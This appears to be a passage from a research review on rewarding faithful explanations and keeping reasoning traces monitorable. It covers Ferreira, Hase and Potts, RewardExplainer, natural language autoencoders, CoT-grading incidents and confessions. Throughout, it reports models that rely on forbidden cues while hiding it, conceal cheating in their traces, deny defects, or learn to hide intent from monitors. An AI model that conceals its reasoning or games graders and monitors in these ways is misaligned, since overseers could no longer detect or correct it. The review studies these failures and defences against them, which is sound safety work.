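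They first checked what existing preference models reward. For 200 algebra problems, they had a large model write a wrong answer, a right answer that admitted using the solution, and a right answer that didn't mention it. When the prompt didn't forbid using the solution, both right answers scored well. When it did, the preference model gave a lower score to the answer that admitted using the solution, but still gave a high score to the one that didn't mention it.

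Ferreira and colleagues tested whether a policy was using the forbidden information by replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and asking again. Before any further training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 74.8 percent of the algebra problems correctly with the solution in its prompt and 56.7 percent without it. It mentioned using the solution in only 1.6 percent of its responses. The model was therefore already breaking the rule, usually without disclosing it.

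The researchers then applied DPO. The policy generated ten responses to each prompt, a preference model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked responses formed a training pair. With the larger of two preference models, accuracy rose to 81.6 percent when the solution was available but only to 57.7 percent when it wasn't. The policy had mainly become better at using the forbidden solution, and only 4.3 percent of its responses disclosed that use.

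Choosing the response that the preference model scored highest out of 16, without any training, had a similar effect. Accuracy on Math Book rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while admissions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. The share of stereotyped answers on BiasQA rose from 56.7 to 72.4 percent.

### Telling the preference model what drove the answer

Ferreira and colleagues fix this by giving the preference model the missing information. For each response, the program samples a second one with the forbidden information removed from the prompt. If the two answers differ, the program adds a sentence to the original response before the preference model scores it: "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." For BiasQA, it adds an equivalent sentence about stereotypes. This is a simple form of causal attribution, which means identifying the inputs that caused an output.

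They tested two rules for adding the sentence. The first adds it whenever the answer changes. The second adds it only when the answer changes from the one the forbidden information favours to a different one. The second rule is more precise, since a sampled answer can change by chance, but the developer must know which answer the information favours.

An explanation counts as unfaithful in this evaluation if the policy gives the favoured answer only when the forbidden information is present, and the explanation doesn't mention using that information. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations for the policy's most likely response and for the majority answer among 16 samples. The preference models have 8 and 27 billion parameters.

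| Training | Math Book, most likely | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, most likely | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| DPO, 8B | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| DPO, 8B, first rule | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| DPO, 8B, second rule | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| DPO, 27B | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| DPO, 27B, first rule | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| DPO, 27B, second rule | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

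Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) made unfaithful explanations more common in six of the eight comparisons with the original model. The two exceptions were the BiasQA results with the smaller preference model, so the harm depends on the choice of preference model. The repair reduced the rate of unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary DPO. It worked well on BiasQA but had only a small effect on Math Book, where the majority rates stayed higher than before DPO.

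A control experiment suggests that the added information matters, not just the wording of the added sentence. When the researchers attached the sentence to every response, the responses chosen as the best of 16 relied on the forbidden information almost as much as before. With the second rule and the larger preference model, the same procedure closed 41 percent of the accuracy gap between prompts with and without the solution, and 71 percent of the corresponding gap on BiasQA.

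The repair does more to discourage rule-breaking than to encourage honesty about it. The program adds its sentence whether or not the response already admits using the solution, so a policy gains nothing by hiding this and little by admitting it. On Math Book with the larger preference model, the second rule lowered the share of responses with an admission from 4.3 to 2.9 percent. Rewarding the admission itself would be one way to train for faithfulness.

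Some of the measurements are also uncertain. A language model judged whether each response admitted using the forbidden information, and it agreed with the researchers' labels on 95 percent of a Math Book sample but only 79 percent of a BiasQA sample. The policies had only 3 and 8 billion parameters. DPO used a fixed set of pairs, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that training with continual feedback might make the problem worse, but they didn't test this.

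The hardest requirement to meet outside an experiment is knowing what to remove. To check whether its model uses postcodes, a bank could change the postcode on each application, see whether the decision changes, and pass the result to the preference model. But the bank would first have to suspect the postcode, and it would also have to change any other detail that reveals where the applicant lives.

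## Rewarding explanations that match the model's own computation

An explanation can be useful, easy to check and well liked but still be false about why the model answered as it did. For example, if a bank refuses an applicant because of their postcode but cites a debt they really have, a reward for faithfulness should give that explanation a low score.

Explanations that match a model's own computation are hard to reward because there is rarely a correct explanation to compare them with. Language models compute with long lists of numbers, called activations, and nobody has a verified description of what a given list means. Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as the reason for an indirect approach, in which researchers reward something that should follow if a description of an activation is accurate.

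If the debt caused the refusal, a reader who knows this should be able to predict the model's decisions on similar applications. Removing the debt from the application should make approval more likely. A description of the model's activations that mentions the debt should also help another model rebuild those activations. Researchers have based a reward on each of these consequences.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

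*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a reasoning trace if it lets another model, the simulator, predict how the policy will answer a changed version of the question. The simulator receives the original question, the policy's trace and answer, and the changed question. The trace counts as faithful if the simulator correctly predicts the policy's answer to the changed question, whether or not that answer is right. For the refused loan, the changed question could be the same application with a different postcode. An explanation that cites only the debt would lead the simulator to predict another refusal, and would fail if the bank's model approved the loan.

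The simulator also makes a prediction without the trace, which shows what the trace contributes. Hase and Potts give extra weight to traces that turn a wrong prediction into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one. The training loss is

loss = −*R* × log *p*(faithful output) − 0.4 × *R* × log[1 − *p*(unfaithful output)]

where an output is a trace with its answer, and the weight *R* is 5 for traces that changed the simulator's success. The first term makes faithful outputs more likely, and the second makes unfaithful ones less likely. If the policy doesn't produce a faithful trace, an untrained copy of it rewrites the trace, in up to 10 attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly. With this rewriting, the method resembles supervised training on selected examples. Without it, and with several samples per question, it is reinforcement learning on the same reward.

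Hase and Potts changed the questions in two ways. The first was to remove a cue that favoured one of two answers, such as a tick beside an option, a fabricated answer key, or a claim that a Stanford professor favours that option. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the six cues used in training changed 35 percent of the answers given by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Six other cues, kept for testing, changed 16 percent of its answers. They included a plea from a user who might lose his job and an answer from a ouija board. Without any cue, two attempts at the same question gave different answers 4 percent of the time.

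In the second, a language model wrote a related question, such as one asking for the least of something instead of the most. Hase and Potts kept only questions where the policy and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator couldn't succeed just by giving its own answer.

In one example, gpt-oss-120b was asked how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a comment in the text marked a wrong option, "four times as much", as correct. Before training, the model chose that option and called it correct. After training, it worked out in its trace that the pull would double, noted that the comment seemed physically wrong, and followed the comment anyway. The answer was still wrong, but a reader could now tell that the model would have answered correctly without the comment. The reward penalizes failing to disclose a cue's influence or claiming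 an influence that wasn't there, but it doesn't penalize relying on the cue.

### How much the traces improved

Most of the time a cue doesn't change the answer, so a simulator can reach high accuracy by assuming that cues never matter. Hase and Potts therefore measure the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised as such)

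A simulator scores 0 if it never predicts that a cue influenced an answer, and 0.8 if it detects 64 percent of influenced answers with no false alarms.

Training gpt-oss-120b raised this measure by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. The simulator did no better than before when it couldn't see the trace, so the improvement came from the traces. On the logic problems, the share of influenced answers detected rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. By the formula, these rates imply a rise of at least 57 points, which is above the reported range, and Hase and Potts don't explain the difference.

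In another experiment, they trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on MMLU questions only and tested it on other datasets as well:

| Test questions | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.0% | 79.1% |
| ARC (science) | 54.7% | 89.8% |
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgements) | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 24.7% | 71.8% |

Training raised the G-mean of Qwen3-235B-A22B on MMLU by about 36 points, while describing the test in the prompt raised it by about 11. On the held-out cues, Qwen3-235B-A22B and the much smaller Qwen3-4B both scored 35 percent before training. After training, the larger model scored 70 percent and the smaller one 61 percent. Training usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

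The gains were much smaller on the related questions written by a model. On the logic problems, the trace added 2.4 points to the simulator's accuracy, up from 1.5, and on one set of ethics questions it added 3 points, also up from 1.5. On the other ethics set and the law questions, the simulator improved about as much when it didn't see the trace, which means the policy's answers had become more predictable without its explanations becoming more informative. There was no gain on MMLU.

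A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests a reason. They put the cue in the changed question instead of the original, so the policy had to guess which cue its trace should discuss. For example, a trace about a marked answer didn't help if the changed question quoted a professor. The policy can disclose a cue in the original question, but it can't describe in advance how it would respond to every possible change.

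Training also helped little on dissuading cues, which argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the G-mean rose from 34 to 72 percent on persuading cues but only from 53 to 57 percent on dissuading ones. The policy fitted the training examples with dissuading cues perfectly but did not learn to disclose such cues in general. Gains also did not transfer between cues and the model-written questions in either direction.

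Reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 78 percent, compared with two hours with rewriting. On held-out cues, it levelled off at about 67 percent, compared with 81 percent with rewriting. It also lengthened the traces from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left their length almost unchanged. It did worse even though Hase and Potts chose the simulator that suited reinforcement learning best. This is probably because reinforcement learning can reinforce only the disclosures that the policy happens to write, and these are rare at first.

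However, a rewritten explanation may not describe how the policy reached its answer. When the cue influenced the answer, the rewriter is instructed to argue strongly for the answer the policy gives without the cue, then state that it will change its answer because of the cue. This correctly describes how the policy behaves with and without the cue, but it doesn't establish that the policy first reached one answer and then switched.

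The policy can also increase its reward by changing its behaviour instead of its explanations. A trace can correct the simulator's prediction only if the simulator is wrong without it, which happens mostly when a cue has changed the answer. Giving such traces a high weight therefore also encourages the policy to follow cues. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large enough models, and they warn that a higher weight could increase that influence.

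### Editing the feature that an explanation names

A prediction can succeed by relying on a feature that only accompanies the real cause. Changing the feature tests more directly whether it is the cause. Ferreira and colleagues did this by removing forbidden information from a prompt, but they gave the result to a preference model as extra information. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to decide which explanations to reinforce.

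One method trains a language model, the explainer, to explain the scores of a reward model, which writes no text. The explainer is given a prompt and two responses, one of which the reward model scored higher, and names features that might account for the difference. For each feature, another language model adds it to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. The feature passes if adding it raises the reward model's score and removing it lowers the score.

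In one example, the prompt asks for the solution of 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. Both responses are wrong. One derives 24 in numbered steps, and the other just gives 4. The reward model scored them 4.812 and 2.391, and the explainer attributed the difference to the step-by-step working. Adding steps to the short response raised its score by 1.312, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.586. The explanation therefore passed the test, and it showed that the reward model favoured worked steps even when they led to a wrong answer.

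The explainer first learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. Then He and colleagues sampled several candidate features for each pair of responses, tested them, and used DPO to train the explainer to favor features that passed both edits over those that failed at least one. They evaluated the trained explainer on 300 new pairs, with three features for each. The table shows the percentage of features that passed both edits when the explainer was Qwen3-4B.

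| Reward model being explained | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 35.57 | 32.33 | 48.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35.00 | 27.14 | 41.43 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.11 | 37.96 | 42.86 |

The explainer outperformed the model that had taught it, so feedback from the edits improved it in a way that imitation could not. Two other explainers gave similar results, and three training runs for the last reward model finished within 2 points of one another.

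Even after training, more than half of the features failed at least one of the edits that tested whether they caused the reward model's score. Yet a judge who saw only a feature and the two responses could tell which response the reward model preferred in 86 to 92 percent of cases, so most features described a real difference between the responses. A reward for identifying the preferred response would therefore have accepted many features that failed the edits.

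The test depends on clean edits, which change only the feature named in the explanation. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the explainer attributed the scores to whether a response answers directly before giving context. The first edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the lower-scored response, and its score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. But that response had been unclear about whether cattle have wings, so the edit also supplied a clear and correct answer. The second edit was cleaner because it moved the answer to the end, and the score fell by only about 1.3 points. Two AI judges gave the edits average marks above 9 out of 10 for changing only what they should, though one judge was the model that had made the edits.

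A feature can pass without being the main cause. Restating the equation before solving it also passed, with changes of +0.719 and −0.469. An explanation that cited only such minor features would be accurate but would leave out the feature that mattered most.

He and colleagues also used the explanations to look for features unrelated to quality, such as padding and polished wording, and added these features to the worse responses in new training pairs for the reward model. Retraining on these pairs raised FsfairX's score on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.22 to 77.84 percent, compared with 74.77 percent for the same amount of general preference data. For Skywork, the advantage over general data was only 0.4 points.

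### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Both of these tests use only a model's inputs and outputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses the model's activations instead. It trains one model, the verbaliser, to describe an activation in English, and another, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor should be unable to recover it.

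For an activation *h* and a description *z*, the verbaliser's reward is

reward = −‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖²

which is minus the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to the same length, and in practice they apply a logarithm to the reward. For the open models they studied, they used GRPO to compare several descriptions of the same activation. The reconstructor trains at the same time, by ordinary regression, to reduce the distance.

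They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

The fraction is 0 for guessing the average activation every time and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If the average squared error is 0.5 for the guess and 0.15 for the reconstructor, the fraction is 0.7.

Both models start as copies of the model being explained, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activation comes from. A fresh copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 writes notes on many text snippets, describing what a language model would need to track at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these notes from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage,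 the reconstructions typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60% to 80%.

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a KL penalty during reinforcement learning keeps the verbaliser's writing close to how it wrote after the supervised stage. Without the penalty, the verbaliser could drift towards text that the reconstructor can use but people can't understand.

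The descriptions appear to capture something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line, before it had written the second, already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings, though the change worked only about half the time.

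The descriptions also helped an AI auditor with a harder task, which was to identify a hidden motive that Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue. The auditor had no access to the training data. According to Anthropic, it succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3 percent with other interpretability tools.

The verbaliser can name a word that never appears in the text around the activation, so its descriptions are not always copied from that text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls such copying text inversion. Its evidence against text inversion includes models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. Across twelve such models, the descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language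 Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also recovered the secret word for most of the models it tested, by describing the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model. The hints may, however, have made the word easier to infer.

### Why false details survive

Many of the specific claims in the descriptions are false. For example, the verbaliser's description of a text about Korean historical records included a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

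The reward helps to explain this. On average, deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim on the right topic did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle may still move the rebuilt activation closer to the original, which would reward the verbaliser for a false statement.

Wrongly describing the model as planning a deception is a more serious error than inventing a source, because readers can catch an invented source by checking the text but have no such record of the model's planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

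Another option is to add a reward for factual accuracy. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a LessWrong post, reports that this made the descriptions more truthful and preserved the information needed for reconstruction. The evidence is weak because it comes from one model and the added reward checks only for exact text matches. The reward also can't correct claims about the model's plans, which have no text to match.

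### When researchers have labels

Some narrow questions do have a reference explanation. For example, interpretability tools can estimate how much a word in the prompt affected the output. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) treated the results of such tools as correct answers and used supervised fine-tuning to train models to describe them. The explanations covered what a model's internal features encode, how its activations affect one another, and which input tokens influenced its output. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds to some extent.

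Models trained to explain their own computation generally explained it better than other models trained to do so, even much more capable ones. Li and colleagues attribute part of this success to privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on its own internal workings in a way that other models can't. This is a reason to train models to explain themselves instead of relying on separate explainers such as He and colleagues' system.

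The explanations can't be more accurate than the tools that supplied the labels, and they can't cover causes that the tools don't measure. Supervision may still be a good starting point. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a model trained with supervision to turn activations into text did worse than competing methods at first, but did better than the strongest of them after DPO.

### False explanations that pass

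Suppose the bank's model relies mainly on postcodes, and applicants from the postcodes it disfavours also tend to have large debts. The choice of test would determine which bad explanations pass.

| Test | An explanation that could pass | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting decisions | "The debt was too large" | The changed applications alter debt and postcode together |
| Editing the named feature | "The debt was too large" | Debt has a small effect of its own, and nothing requires the explanation to name the larger one |
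| Rebuilding the activation | "The applicant enjoys sailing" | The reconstructor has learned that sailing stands for the postcode |

Better changes to the application would fix the first case, and comparing effect sizes would help with the second. The third is harder to fix because the statement about sailing works as a private code between two models. The reconstructor learns from whatever the verbaliser writes, so a description can give it the right information even when the words don't have their ordinary meaning.

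In some early experiments without the supervised stage, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their final models for hidden codes. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code that depends on the choice or order of words, but it can't rule out one that depends on false statements, since these changes preserve what the statements mean.

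*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that such a code is possible. In its experiments, a verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B was first trained on entirely implausible statements instead of sensible notes. After reinforcement learning, reconstruction was nearly as accurate as with a sensible start, although 99.3 percent of the verbaliser's statements were implausible. A KL penalty does not prevent this, because it keeps the verbaliser close to whatever it learned at the start. The plausibility of Anthropic's descriptions may therefore come more from Claude's initial notes than from the reward.

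A description can also identify an activation without explaining what it contains. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the cycle of description and reconstruction was working, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple classifiers applied directly to the activations were better at determining their contents.

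Private codes are less likely to develop in the other two tests, because the model that reads the explanation doesn't train alongside the one that writes it. Hase and Potts's simulator and the model that edits responses in He and colleagues' test both have fixed weights, so they have to read a trace in its ordinary sense. A policy might still find phrases that push a fixed simulator towards the right prediction for the wrong reason, as policies do with fixed verifiers. Scoring the finished traces with a simulator from a different model family would help reveal this.

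## Leaving the reasoning unrewarded so that it can be monitored

Hase and Potts score reasoning traces to make them more honest. Some safety researchers prefer not to score them, because a trace is good evidence of what a model is doing only if training hasn't taught the model what its reasoning should look like. On this view, developers may reward the answer, and perhaps an explanation written for the user, but should read the trace without rewarding it.

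An automated system called a monitor does most of the reading and flags suspicious traces so that developers can block the output or investigate. A model is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can determine from its traces what the model is doing. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since a trace that omits half the causes of a decision may still show that the model intends to cheat.

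### Why a score could spoil the evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, bases its case on how language models compute. While a model produces one token, information passes through a fixed number of layers and can't return to an earlier one. It can only get back to the earlier layers through the text, which the model reads again before it writes the next token. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written reasoning. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but this is only a tendency, and training could remove it.

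The argument also assumes that people can understand the traces. Models learn to write from human language, and Korbak and colleagues think that current models still use it in their traces much as people do. The argument further assumes that the reward depends only on the answer, so that a trace affects the reward only by making the answer better or worse. A model would then not be penalized for revealing bad intentions in its trace, even if it would be for revealing them in its answer.

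Scoring the trace removes that protection. If a grader deducts points whenever a trace mentions cheating, the policy can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it, and both get the same score. OpenAI found that strong supervision directly on the chain of thought can teach models to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave.

Supporters differ on how strict the rule should be. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on whatever they use to find out whether a model is misbehaving. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that some ways of scoring the reasoning would make models much safer, and accept that a developer might trade a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour. They also warn that a harmless-looking trace doesn't prove a model safe, since the model may do the incriminating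 part of its reasoning without writing it down.

### What developers do

OpenAI recommended the rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for reinforcement learning published on September 29, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. DeepSeek-AI, by contrast, scored DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for safety and language.

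OpenAI and Anthropic have also both accidentally exposed reasoning traces to graders. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least Anthropic's second such incident. At OpenAI, a grader could see the traces in 1.5 percent of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

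OpenAI investigated and concluded that its mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Seeing the traces made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but points out that the tests could have missed a small effect, such as the traces changing 1 percent of the affected grader's scores. That would be only 15 in every 100,000 episodes, but it would still amount to 1.5 billion tokens of training if the whole run used ten trillion, as the review guesses. The review estimates a roughly 3 percent chance that the models learned to leave worrying things, such as a desire for power, out of their traces.

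Hiding traces from graders may not be enough to keep a model monitorable. TNW (2026) reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since proposed monitorability as a criterion for letting developers exceed a first limit on capability, because the company finds that monitoring gets harder as models improve. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed an agreement in November 2026 with an outside group, Apollo Research, which will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether the reasoning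 behind such subversion would be detectable.

### When the same weights write both texts

A developer could leave the trace unscored and still reward an explanation written for the reader, such as the summary that follows the trace. DeepSeek-AI did this when it rewarded helpfulness. But the same weights produce both the trace and the explanation, so rewarding one can change the other.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a reward for a pleasing explanation also reinforces the private reasoning before it. A developer can prevent this by applying the explanation's advantage only to the explanation's tokens, much as CREDO does with its analysis. But the same weights produce both the explanation and the reasoning, so a policy that learns never to express doubt to readers may also express less of it in its traces. Korbak and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025 for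 outputs trained to please a preference model. They also noted that raters who can see the traces may favour answers with nicer ones, and a reward model trained on those choices could pass on that preference without reading any traces.

Research from 2026 suggests that the concern is justified. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker et al., 2026) cites a study by Hadida and colleagues in which supervising only the outputs led to obscured reasoning, even on tasks outside the training data. Redwood Research also treats this spillover as an observed effect. It finds it very plausible that spillover matters more than the accidental grading at OpenAI, and warns against focusing too much on keeping graders away from traces.

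These findings show that spillover can happen, but not how much of it an ordinary explanation reward causes. The amount probably depends on what the reward discourages. If readers mark down explanations that admit to a shortcut, the reward encourages the policy to conceal shortcuts, and the concealment may spread to its reasoning traces. A reward for showing each step of a sum doesn't encourage concealment.

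OpenAI has tested a reward designed to avoid this conflict. After answering, the model writes a separate report, called a confession, on whether it misbehaved. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, never penalizes the model for what it admits there, and keeps the confession's score out of the reward for the answer. Models trained this way admit to bad behaviour even when they hide it in the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the quality of a response normally combines correctness, completeness, honesty and style, so a single reward for all of them may not favour honesty. Confessions also work when the model answers without a chain of thought, so they could be a backup for monitoring. But training the model to confess honestly could still change its chain of thought, because the same weights produce both.

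### Unscored reasoning can deteriorate too

Several studies support the objection that leaving the trace unscored doesn't keep it informative. Yu and colleagues found that answer-only training can leave a model with traces that its answers barely depend on. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for correctness alone lowered the legibility of traces by 2.1 points, while training for faithfulness alone raised it by 1.5.

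This weakens the case for answer-only rewards, but an illegible trace may be less dangerous than a clear one that conceals the model's intentions. Developers know they can't rely on a trace they can't read, while the clear one gives them false confidence.

Long traces are expensive, so developers sometimes reward short ones, but this also breaks the rule against scoring the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues measured the effect of rewarding brevity with a method from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). An AI judge rates each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Anwar and colleagues combined the two ratings into one score, which fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on graduate-level science questions after 200 training steps with a brevity reward.

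### Giving the explanation to another model

Developers could avoid spillover by having a separate model write the explanation. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) similarly suggests that if a model's reasoning becomes unreadable, another model could be trained to translate it into text that a monitor can use. If the first model's weights are frozen, as in Kim and Lee's system, rewards for the translation can't alter its reasoning.

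This reply is the least tested. Kim and Lee measured whether their translator preserved the answer, but not whether it preserved signs of misbehaviour. A translator rewarded for clarity might remove the remark that a monitor needs, so developers would still have to give the monitor the original trace.

### Rewarding information instead of appearance

The most direct challenge to the rule is that rewarding a trace for faithfulness differs from rewarding it for looking good. A trace can look good to a grader by leaving out something embarrassing, but the same omission would lower its reward if the reward depended on how well the trace accounts for the output. Hase and Potts's simulator is one way to compute such a reward, and Anwar and colleagues tested another that needs neither a monitor nor labelled examples of misbehaviour.

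For each prompt, their policy writes several traces, each followed by an output. The program then calculates how probable each output would be after its own trace and after the others:

reward = [log *p*(output | prompt, own trace) − log(average of *p*(output | prompt, trace) over all the traces)] ÷ length of output

Suppose an output of one token has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is about 0.83. If the output is equally probable after all four traces, the reward is 0, even if its own trace sounds thoughtful. The program caps the reward for the most informative quarter of traces so that training concentrates on the rest. A penalty also keeps the output that follows a trace close to what the original model would have written after that trace, which discourages the model from giving words private meanings.

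One experiment started with a model that often cheated on programming tasks and concealed this in its reasoning traces. After further training, a fixed monitor read the traces.

| Model | Programs that cheated | Programs that were correct | Cheating detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
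| Reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, the monitor caught far more of the remaining cheating and raised few false alarms, but it still missed most of the cheating. The model also cheated less, mainly because it now wrote traces that already led to correct code. In a second experiment, on a customer-support model that denied product defects, denials fell from 55.6 to 24.5 percent, and the monitor's detection rate for the remaining denials rose from 39.5 to 93.1 percent. For the model trained to be brief, the method restored 56.3 percent of the score lost on the science questions and kept 80.2 percent of the reduction in length.

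This is good evidence that rewarding a trace can make it more revealing. Anwar and colleagues also found that, after accounting for length, the brevity-trained model was not meaningfully better at controlling its traces on the science questions. This matters because OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats the lack of such control as a safety advantage. But Anwar and colleagues had deliberately damaged these models, and they leave open whether the gains would survive later training or pressure to evade a monitor. The reward is also vulnerable to leakage, since a trace can raise it by writing out the output word for word in advance.

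Rewarding the monitor's accuracy directly is less promising. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which this produced limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a verdict of right or wrong contains little information about how the policy should change its trace.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with AI judges in *Learning to Be Monitored*. They trained models on pairs of prompts in which one prompt contained an added influence, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to lie. In one of their three methods, judges scored the trace and the final answer separately, and the scores formed the reward. The other two taught models to imitate versions of themselves that had extra guidance on describing the influence. All three generally made the influence easier to detect, so a trace doesn't always become less informative when a grader can see it.

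Their work also shows how uncertain such measurements are. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 20 percent of the time, and 50 percent of the time when the prompt suggests it. At least 60 percent of the wrong answers given after the suggestion must then be due to it, but nobody can tell which ones. Let *R* be this share and *D* the share of all those wrong answers for which the monitor reports the suggestion's influence. Fu and colleagues prove that

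(*D* + *R* − 1) ÷ *R* ≤ detection rate for answers the suggestion caused ≤ *D* ÷ *R*

with both limits kept between 0 and 1. If *D* is also 0.6, the monitor catches somewhere between a third and all of the answers that the suggestion caused. An earlier metric reports only the upper limit. After one of the imitation methods, Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of logic problems with suggested answers rose by 12.45 points when calculated from the upper limit and fell by 6.22 points when calculated from the lower one.

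## What answer-only training does to explanations, and what an added reward changes

Developers who score only a model's answers, not its reasoning traces, assume that this training will keep the traces informative. Yu and colleagues tested that assumption on 40 kinds of puzzle, then tested the effect of adding a reward for the reasoning. Other teams that have run similar comparisons disagree about whether the extra reward raises or lowers accuracy.

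### Causal importance and sufficiency

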